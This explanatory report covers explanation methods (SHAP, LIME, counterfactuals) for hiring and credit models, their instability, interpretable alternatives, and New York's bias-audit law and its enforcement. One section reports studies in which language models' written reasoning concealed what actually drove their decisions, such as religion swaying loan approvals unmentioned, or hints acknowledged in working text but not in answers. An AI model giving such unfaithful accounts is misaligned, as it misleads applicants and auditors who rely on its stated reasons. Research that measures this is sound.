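Here φᵢ is the share of input i, d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. To get v(S), the program gives the inputs in S the applicant's values, fills in the rest from a comparison group, and averages the model's scores. The formula then averages the effect of adding input i over every order in which the inputs can be added.

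In the example, the program starts at 0.50. Adding the applicant's experience lowers the score to 0.38, and then adding her lack of a certificate lowers it to 0.28. In the other order, the score goes from 0.50 to 0.40 and then to 0.28. Her experience lowers the score by 0.12 either way. But if the model subtracted a further 0.06 for anyone who lacked both experience and a certificate, and the program compared her with someone who had both, the extra penalty would fall on whichever input was added second. SHAP averages over the two orders, so it would attribute 0.03 of the penalty to each input.

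With 20 inputs, there are over a million sets to try, so general-purpose versions of SHAP test only a sample. TreeSHAP, a version for tree-based models, calculates the shares exactly.

**LIME** builds a simple approximation of the model around one applicant. It makes thousands of altered copies of her application, gets the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. In this example it would recover the formula's own weights, 0.04 per year and 0.20 for the certificate. These weights show how sensitive the score is to each input, whereas SHAP's shares show how far each input moved her score from the average.

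**A counterfactual explanation** comes from searching for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.40

Here x is her application, x′ is an altered version, f is the model's score and d measures how far apart the two versions are. With the certificate alone she would have scored 0.48. With three more years of experience she would have scored 0.40, just enough. The program's answer depends on how its designer measures distance. If a certificate counts as two years of experience, adding the certificate is the smaller change, but if it counts as four, adding three years of experience is smaller. The designer also has to rule out changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

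The SHAP and counterfactual explanations are both accurate for this applicant, but they suggest different actions. She may wait three years before applying again if the employer tells her that experience lowered her score most, or take a course if she learns that the certificate would have been enough.

### Compared with whom?

Every attribution compares the applicant with someone, and changing the comparison can change the main reason. Suppose the employer compares her with other junior applicants, who average three years' experience and half of whom hold the certificate. Her experience now lowers her score by only 0.04, while not having the certificate still lowers it by 0.10. The certificate has become the main reason, although the model, the applicant and her score are the same.

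A natural way to explain a credit refusal is to compare the applicant with people the lender approved. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a procedure that groups related inputs into factors a customer would recognise, such as credit history. The procedure then divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among those factors, and the factors with the largest shares go into the refusal notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages the result over several approved applicants so that it doesn't depend on one person's profile. With either method, the lender should record which approved profiles it used.

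*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing inputs. No version did best on every technical test. One version fills in missing inputs using data from people who resemble the applicant, so the shares it assigns to each input reflect correlations in the data as well as the model's behaviour. If a model uses career breaks but not sex, this version could still attribute part of a rejection to sex, because more women than men take career breaks. An auditor looking for proxies might find that useful, but it would be wrong as a statement of what the model did.

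### Explanations that change when nothing else does

Running an explanation again is an easy way to check it. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same people, drawing a new comparison group of 100 each time. With a neural network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs gave different leading factors in 42.9% of comparisons. A better way of choosing the comparison group reduced this to 32.0%. Explanations could vary between runs even when the model's prediction was confident.

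In one example from a German credit dataset, SHAP attributed an applicant's unfavourable result to the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration on one run, and to savings, the current account and credit history on another. That applicant was unusual, since the leading factor in the German data stayed first in about 96% of runs. Rankings probably change most when several factors have nearly equal shares. The shares may then change only trivially, but a letter that names only the top reason would give a different one.

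These tests used general-purpose versions of SHAP. A bank that runs TreeSHAP on a tree-based model avoids much of the sampling problem but still has to choose a comparison group. Consistent explanations are also not necessarily accurate. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with a compressed summary of the data, repeated runs agreed much better with each other but often disagreed with the result for the full dataset. For a decision tree, the top three factors differed from that result by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

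Retraining the model can also change the reasons. Income and the ratio of debt to income tend to be correlated, so a credit model can rely on either and predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated like this, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stay stable across retrained models and rank every input. In 68% of 77 public datasets, the most important input changed between training runs. A refusal notice that cites income can still be true of the particular model that refused the applicant, so the paper goes too far in calling such a notice "a coin flip". But a bank that retrains every quarter may give two identical customers different reasons.

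Importance rankings are more stable for inputs that clearly matter. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared how predictors ranked across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors kept similar ranks, while others changed rank. The paper cautions lenders against relying on a high-ranked but unstable factor in refusal notices.

Routine data preparation can affect an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census data, then gave the unchanged model broad age bands instead of people's exact ages. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of 120 people, while between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class but had a large change in age's share of the SHAP explanation. Some change is legitimate because the model received a different age. The ranking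 of inputs barely changed, which is reassuring for letters that list reasons without figures. When Patel repeated LIME with nothing changed, it was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

Earlier research that Patel cites found that the methods also often disagree with each other about the same prediction, and that practitioners settled these disagreements by rules of thumb. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared how SHAP and LIME ranked the 17 inputs to one credit model overall. Eight inputs appeared in both top tens, though two random top tens would share about six. LIME's top input, whether the borrower owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. The methods measure different things, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong, but a lender free to choose between them could give whichever reason it preferred.

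Organisations can also deliberately make a biased model's explanations look innocent, so auditors should not accept a vendor's own explanations as proof of fairness.

### Whether explanations help people spot a biased model

A stable and accurate explanation is of little use if readers can't see a problem in it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a crude model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. Because most people in the data passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than one that predicted that everyone would pass.

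The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each, with the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's profile and basic facts about the model. A second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts and similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it showed which inputs the model used. People who saw the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also trusted it more than the group that saw the least. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people noticed problems with race or gender, a higher share than in the other two. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

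The result counts against thick information packs, but the study did not test whether a good attribution would have revealed what was wrong with the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this, with 818 participants, most of them not experts. They judged seven loan decisions from a model that favoured men. Two of the applicants were a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got opposite results. Different groups saw different displays, including those of SHAP and LIME. The researchers used the same underlying shares wherever they could, so the study mainly compared ways of presenting an explanation.

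People understood LIME's display best. Across the displays, those who understood the model better saw more bias and trusted it less, which is the right response to a biased model. In a follow-up experiment, adding explicit numbers to a set of graphs raised understanding by 0.68 standard deviations but perceived bias by only 0.22. In another, changing only the design of the display led people to perceive less bias in an equally unfair model.

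The two studies are consistent if what matters is whether an explanation shows the input that causes the unfairness. Kaufman and colleagues listed sex among the inputs and showed its effect, whereas Correll and colleagues hid the effects of race and gender. Real hiring tools usually leave out sex and race, so a reader would have to recognise a career break or a postcode as a proxy, which neither study tested.

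Explanations may not improve the work of professional reviewers either. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Only some of the reviews came with a SHAP-style explanation. None of the eight versions reliably made reviewers more accurate than the model's score alone, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Adding explanations to a recruiter's screen may therefore make recruiters more confident without improving their decisions. The study covered fraud and other risk decisions, so recruiters might behave differently, but an employer should test this before counting explanations as a safeguard.

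### Using a model people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, meaning models nobody can follow. An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation, so organisations don't need a second program that might explain the decision incorrectly.

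In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that simple models generally predict as well as complex ones for tables of data with uncertain outcomes, such as whether someone will commit another crime. This answers the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. Chance affects those outcomes so much that many different models predict them about equally well, and some of those models are likely to be simple. She counts a model as simple if it fits on a sheet of paper, such as a points table, a small decision tree or a set of curves, one for each input, whose values the user adds up.

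She reached this view partly through work on predicting manhole fires in New York. Complex methods predicted the fires no better than a basic statistical model, and engineers who could understand the basic model helped her team find faults in the data. An employer could benefit in the same way if a recruiter noticed that a points table treated parental leave as unemployment.

Recent comparisons mostly support her, though with some loss of accuracy in some cases. They use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

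| Source | Interpretable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) | 0.8430 | 0.8439 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) | 0.900 | 0.917 |

The difference in the health study is negligible. In the other comparison, the black box would rank about 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. That paper concludes that a black box with computed explanations can be a good compromise, because a predictor built from the explanations alone nearly matched the black box.

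*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that a well-known 2015 credit-scoring benchmark found larger gains, of 3 to 5 AUC points, for methods that combine many models. Rudin would probably reply that such gains are smaller when the comparison is with modern interpretable models rather than older linear ones. However, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, so an employer or bank would have to try several on its own data.

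Some newer models are only partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts a large neural network so that each prediction is a weighted average of past cases, with visible weights. The adapted model's accuracy was within 0.2% of the original's on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see which earlier borrowers affected a prediction, but a neural network would still determine which borrowers were similar.

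For credit files and game scores, the evidence is good enough that an organisation that wants to use a black-box model should have to show that an interpretable one predicts materially worse on the organisation's data. An interpretable model can still be unfair. For example, a points table can deduct ten points for a career break, but anyone who sees the table can object to the deduction.

For text and images, however, Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate, and nobody has a points table that can process the text of a CV. An employer could compromise by having a language model extract facts such as years of experience and certificates, then scoring those facts with a readable formula. A recruiter can check the extracted facts against the CV. The employer would lose whatever else the language model could have learned from the text, and would still need to check that the extraction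 works equally well for different groups.

### Whether a language model's written reasoning is the real reason

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often isn't what researchers call faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer, even though it looks like a ready-made explanation.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models from 2025 on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their software generated factors that might affect a decision and ran paired tests on each one. It classed a factor as a hidden influence if the factor shifted decisions significantly and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

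Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, it reasoned that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable problem, and in the approval, that good credit outweighed the same debts. A loan officer who read either answer alone would have found it sensible. Across 2,500 applications, a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the religion changed the decision.

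All seven models had hidden influences of this kind, some of them unrelated to protected characteristics. Two models, for instance, favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. An unmentioned factor may still be legitimate. The method can find only factors that its software generates, and changing one detail of an application may accidentally alter others. In a test with planted biases, it found 34 of 40 hidden ones and wrongly reported none of the 40 that the model stated openly.

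An organisation that stores only a model's answers can lose evidence of what influenced them. Many models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. In *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers put hints in questions and checked whether the models mentioned them. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its working texts and in none of its answers.

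The exact rate of faithful reasoning is uncertain. Two automatic graders in the same study put it at 69.7% and 82.6% overall. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which the rate was as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. Checking the reasoning for bias is also not a reliable way to detect bias in the answer. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was generally below 0.6.

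An auditor who finds an applicant's ethnicity mentioned in the reasoning has good reason to investigate, but the lack of a mention is little evidence that ethnicity played no part. An employer should copy the reasoning into a rejection letter only after changing the stated factor and confirming that the decision changes too.

### What looking inside the model can add

Researchers with full access to a language model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They run the model on text about men and text about women, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a "direction" that represents gender inside the model. If removing that direction changes whom the model recommends, gender was affecting the decision, even if the model's written reasoning never mentioned it.

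*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) uses this kind of intervention to reduce race and gender bias in hiring decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) uses internal evidence from 29 models to look for the source of such bias. It found that the training meant to make models behave well had shifted their internal representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring, a cause that testing the finished models' outputs could not have located as precisely.

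However, removing a direction does not reliably correct bias. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested this on two models that recommend books and films, and the recommendations for men and women moved further apart. The intervention seems to have disrupted the models without making them neutral. An organisation that edits a model's internals therefore has to retest the model's decisions. Most employers couldn't make such edits, because they rent a language model over the internet and never see its activations. The provider would have to make them, or an auditor to whom the provider gives full access.

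### Which explanation suits whom

**The person affected** first needs a counterfactual, which tells her what would have changed the result. She should also get the main attributions, so that she can spot any that rest on a mistake. The employer in the example could write: "You scored 0.28 and we interviewed people who scored at least 0.40. Compared with the average applicant, you lost 0.12 for experience and 0.10 for not having the certificate. With the certificate, you would have scored 0.48." It should add that the cut-off may be different next time, so that she doesn't pay for a course believing it guarantees an interview.

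A counterfactual is also easy to verify. An authority can enter the same application with the certificate added and check whether the model returns 0.48, provided the employer has kept the version of the model that rejected her. This check would address much of the Vienna court's concern about false explanations in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A single rerun cannot confirm that experience lowered her score by 0.12, because that figure depends on the comparison group.

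An interpretable model is the best choice for a deployer whenever the data come in a table. If the deployer uses a black box, it should run the attribution several times, report only the reasons that keep recurring, and record the comparison group and model version. The repeated runs can be quick. In one of Hwang and colleagues' setups, SHAP took about ten seconds per person on a single processor, so five runs for a rejected applicant would take less than a minute.

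The auditor should treat attributions as leads, then test them by changing the inputs herself. Barach ranked decisions by how much of the attribution went to protected traits and their proxies, and this ranking was worse than chance at finding the decisions those inputs had reversed (AUC 0.265). Ranking by how far the score moved when he replaced those inputs did much better (AUC 0.963). His definition of a reversed decision again favours his own method, but the attribution ranking has a real weakness because it ignores how close each applicant was to the cut-off. For a language model, the auditor should run paired tests whatever the written reasoning contains, and ask for internal access if the tests reveal a gap she can't explain.

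## Whether compulsory audits find bias: the record in New York

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It has enforced the requirement, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Researchers have found few published audits, and many of those show little about how any particular employer's tool treats applicants.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows employers to use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines this audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must at least test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company or the outcome, although the company pays the fee.

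The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool and what characteristics the tool assesses. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process. But the employer can usually refuse, because it has to offer an alternative only where another law requires one, for example because of a disability (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum impact ratio.

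The law takes its list of groups from the categories that large employers must report to the EEOC. The EEOC voted this month to end that reporting, so an employer could argue that there are no longer any categories for an auditor to test. A court might well reject that argument and apply the categories that existed when the city passed the law. The city could remove the doubt by listing the groups itself.

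### How the final rules narrowed the law

Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in its final rules of April 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two delays. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Most people would read the law's own wording more broadly, to include a score that a recruiter weighs alongside a CV.

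Suppose two employers buy the same screening tool. One counts the tool's score for 40% of its decision and the CV and interview for 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other counts the interview for 40% and the score and CV for 30% each, so it doesn't. The same model scores both employers' applicants, but only the first employer's applicants can read an audit of it. Nobody outside the second employer can check its percentages, and a recruiter who sees a low score may give it more weight than the employer's policy allows.

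### Few employers publish an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff.

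The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer in this group might not use such a tool, might have decided that the final rules exempt it, or might have hidden its audit so well that the students missed it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law. The researchers emailed employers to check, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

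In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that some employers had paid them to audit tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had removed its audit from its website. An archived copy showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the employer may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

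Employers have a financial reason not to publish poor audit results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for such a lawsuit. This probably helps explain why only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, even though auditors interviewed for the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule.

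### How the city has enforced it

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases concern the law's requirements for audits, not whether the tools were biased. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

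DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find offenders. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the City Council that it had not received a significant number. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Applicants who never see a notice are also unlikely to know they have grounds to complain. Mayuga added that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when it took on the law.

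The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it would gain if employers took the advice.

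DCWP also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that he wants to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing city laws. The city has also ordered a study of how automated tools affect its own employees, including in hiring, according to legislation on intro.nyc. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in June 2025, so a first fine would be a clear sign that Levine's approach differs.

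### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' nine low ratios out of 386, because the reports they examined contained about 30 ratios each and a single low one puts an audit in the 53%. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially those for small groups. Most of the comparisons with a low ratio showed no clear pattern in which group did badly and which did best, but in 41% of them a non-white group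 had been selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate.

Compulsory audits do turn up possible signs of bias, but a reader often can't tell whether those signs apply to the employer that posted the audit. Local Law 144 lets an auditor combine data from many employers that use the same tool, and the combined figures may include few or none of that employer's applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Shared data could explain this, but the audits did not make the reason clear. In 62% of all the audits, the researchers couldn't identify which jobs the tool was for.

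Auditors may use test data if there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so auditing them cannot reveal bias in the tool. In another case, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

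Companies still made broad claims about their audit results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", including in audits that lacked group data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

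### What missing data can hide

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Local Law 144 requires the audit to state how many such applicants there were, but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues show how far this could distort a result by calculating the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have had:

lowest rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

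highest rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to group B, and 50% of applicants in the group with the highest selection rate. Another 50 applicants did not state their group.

| | Selected | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 40 | 100 | 40% | 0.80 |
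| All 50 belong to group B, and the tool rejected them | 40 | 150 | 27% | 0.53 |
| All 50 belong to group B, and the tool selected them | 90 | 150 | 60% | 1.20 |

The published ratio of 0.80 just meets the four-fifths rule, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. At the top of that range, group B would have the highest selection rate.

In the audits that disclosed enough for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, if group B made up 30% of the known applicants, it would gain 15 of the 50 unknown ones, and its ratio would be between 0.70 and 0.96.

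An auditor can narrow the range further because she normally knows which applicants the tool selected, even when she doesn't know their group. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 unknown applicants, the ratio is lowest if only the 25 rejected applicants among them belonged to group B, and highest if only the 25 selected applicants did, so it must lie between 0.64 and 1.04. An auditor could do these sums in minutes from data she already has. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish such ranges, along with the selection rate of applicants who did not state their group.

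### How pooling jobs can hide a gap

Combining data from different jobs can hide a real gap between groups. Suppose an employer uses a tool for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (group B) |
| Warehouse worker | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (group A) |
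| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a large and statistically significant gap, but the pooled audit shows perfect equality because the gaps offset each other. A group B applicant rejected for an analyst job is not helped by the fact that the tool favours her group for warehouse jobs.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% from each group for another. If group B applies mostly for the second job and group A mostly for the first, group B's combined selection rate will be lower. An employer should therefore want separate figures too, since they could show that a tool that looks biased in a pooled audit selects both groups at the same rate for each job.

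The pymetrics records show how much pooling can hide in practice. Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the vendor's recommendations and found that the tool had recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants, was about 0.90. An earlier pooled analysis published by pymetrics' own researchers also found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

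The results looked much worse when broken down by position. The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants were 10.6% of those tested but received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for these jobs at the same rate as the most-recommended group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. Positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 14.7% of applications from Asian applicants, and the equivalent shortfall was 29,320.

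Black women were even more exposed, with 43.8% of their applications going to positions that had adverse impact against them. Combining positions by occupation hid nearly all the racial gaps, leaving visible only those affecting Black and Asian applicants for architecture and engineering jobs. An audit that reported one figure for "finance jobs" could therefore still miss adverse impact in a particular finance job.

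The data end in December 2022, before the city began to enforce Local Law 144, so the study tests pooling rather than the law. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example for vendors appears to pool data from all of a vendor's clients. A vendor with results like these could have followed that example and published a clean audit.

Testing each position separately leaves fewer applicants in each comparison. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out more than half of the positions when they looked for gaps affecting Black applicants. An auditor could reasonably test each position that has enough applicants, pool the rest only if they are similar, and report both figures.

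### Rejections that no single audit would count

An audit under Local Law 144 also cannot show whether the same people are rejected by one employer after another. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were turned down for all four. Some of these repeated rejections occurred because employers shared 42 of the models, so an applicant could get the same score from two companies while believing that each had assessed her separately.

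The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 models to see how they would have fared if they had applied everywhere. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, but someone who applied for only a few jobs could easily miss those models.

Few people in this dataset were affected. About 84% of applicants used pymetrics only once, and only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. The software rejected about 20 of those 522 (4%) every time. The harm could be much greater with a vendor that screens for most employers in an industry, but nobody has comparable data from one.

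The study also had no measure of how good the applicants were, and the researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a fairer model that worked as well. The findings may not apply to software that scores CVs rather than games. The researchers expect the missing data on race to make their totals too low. That is likely for the number of people affected, but the gap in a given position could be larger or smaller than measured, for the same reason as in the New York audits.

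pymetrics allowed the researchers to publish whatever they found, apart from confidential company information. They worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

### Whether the audits changed what employers do

There is little evidence on whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination in hiring, and Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell. Researchers would need selection rates for the same employers from before and after July 2023, but the law does not require anyone to collect the earlier figures.

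One employer did report a change. It told the researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply with the law. If the tools are biased, this protects applicants in the city from them, but it leaves those applicants with human recruiters, who may be no fairer and whose decisions nobody has to audit.

The law was supposed to work partly through applicants, who would read the audits and avoid employers with bad results. The students' experience suggests that this rarely happens. They clicked through an average of 19 pages in their unsuccessful searches for audit reports, and none of the reports they found explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a clear report would be of limited use to people who need a job and can't be choosy.

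Employers also do not reliably repeat their audits. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, they found a 2024 successor for only 13. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it harder to see whether a tool improved. A public register would solve that problem and give DCWP a list of employers whose audits had lapsed.

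The New York record reflects badly on Local Law 144, but it is weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general, because employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied and the city rarely checked. A law that required results for each job to be sent to a regulator and fined employers for missing audits might do better, but no American state has tried one.

### What other states have done since

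California, Illinois and Colorado have all passed rules on AI in hiring without copying New York's yearly audit. In California and Illinois, where the rules are already in force, testing for bias is voluntary.

California's approach addresses one of New York's main problems by giving employers a reason to test thoroughly. Employers there can use good testing in their defence, and a pooled audit that ignored the job in question would not help much in court. But an employer that finds a gap still has no duty to tell anyone. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex compliance demands on employers in the state.

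Colorado has scaled back its requirements the most. Its 2024 law would have required employers to assess high-risk systems every year from February 2026. Legislators first postponed the start to June 2026, then replaced the assessments with lighter notice and disclosure duties, which begin next month.

Illinois law prohibits discriminatory effects, whereas New York's Local Law 144 only requires employers to disclose impact ratios. A rejected applicant in Chicago can therefore challenge a gap in outcomes between groups, but she has no published audit that would reveal it.

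## Whether auditors should collect data on race, health and other sensitive traits

New York's auditors often did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and auditors in Europe may have no data on ethnicity or disability. If nobody recorded which applicants are disabled, an auditor cannot check whether a hiring tool rejects them more often. But an employer that asks every applicant about health and ethnicity creates a file that hackers could steal and managers could use to discriminate.

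*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the dangers LinkedIn saw in using data on race to test its own systems for racial bias. Someone might work out an individual's race from figures that should describe only groups. The company might later reuse the data for another purpose, and members might stop trusting the company. These harms fall hardest on the people such tests should protect, and they grow with the amount of data and the time a company keeps it. Organisations do use such data against people, as the Dutch tax administration did when it fed citizenship into its risk model.

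### The general ban and the exception for finding bias

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing special category data, which includes ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but an applicant who fears that refusing will count against her isn't choosing freely. Another covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that no EU law at the time specifically allowed such processing to detect bias.

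The AI Act filled that gap with Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to find and correct bias. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a wider permission, Article 4a. Providers may rely on this permission only "to the extent strictly necessary", and must meet six conditions on top of the GDPR's ordinary rules.

| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What it means for a vendor testing a screening tool |
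|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | The vendor must first consider methods such as paired tests with invented CVs, and show what they would miss. |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, and the scoring software cannot read the ethnicity column. |
| (c) Strict controls on access, with documentation | Only authorised analysts bound by confidentiality can open the file, and the vendor records when they do. |
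| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | The vendor cannot send the file to a client or a university. |
| (e) Deletion once the provider has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The vendor cannot keep the file for next year's audit. |
| (f) Written reasons in the GDPR processing records | The vendor must explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not do. |

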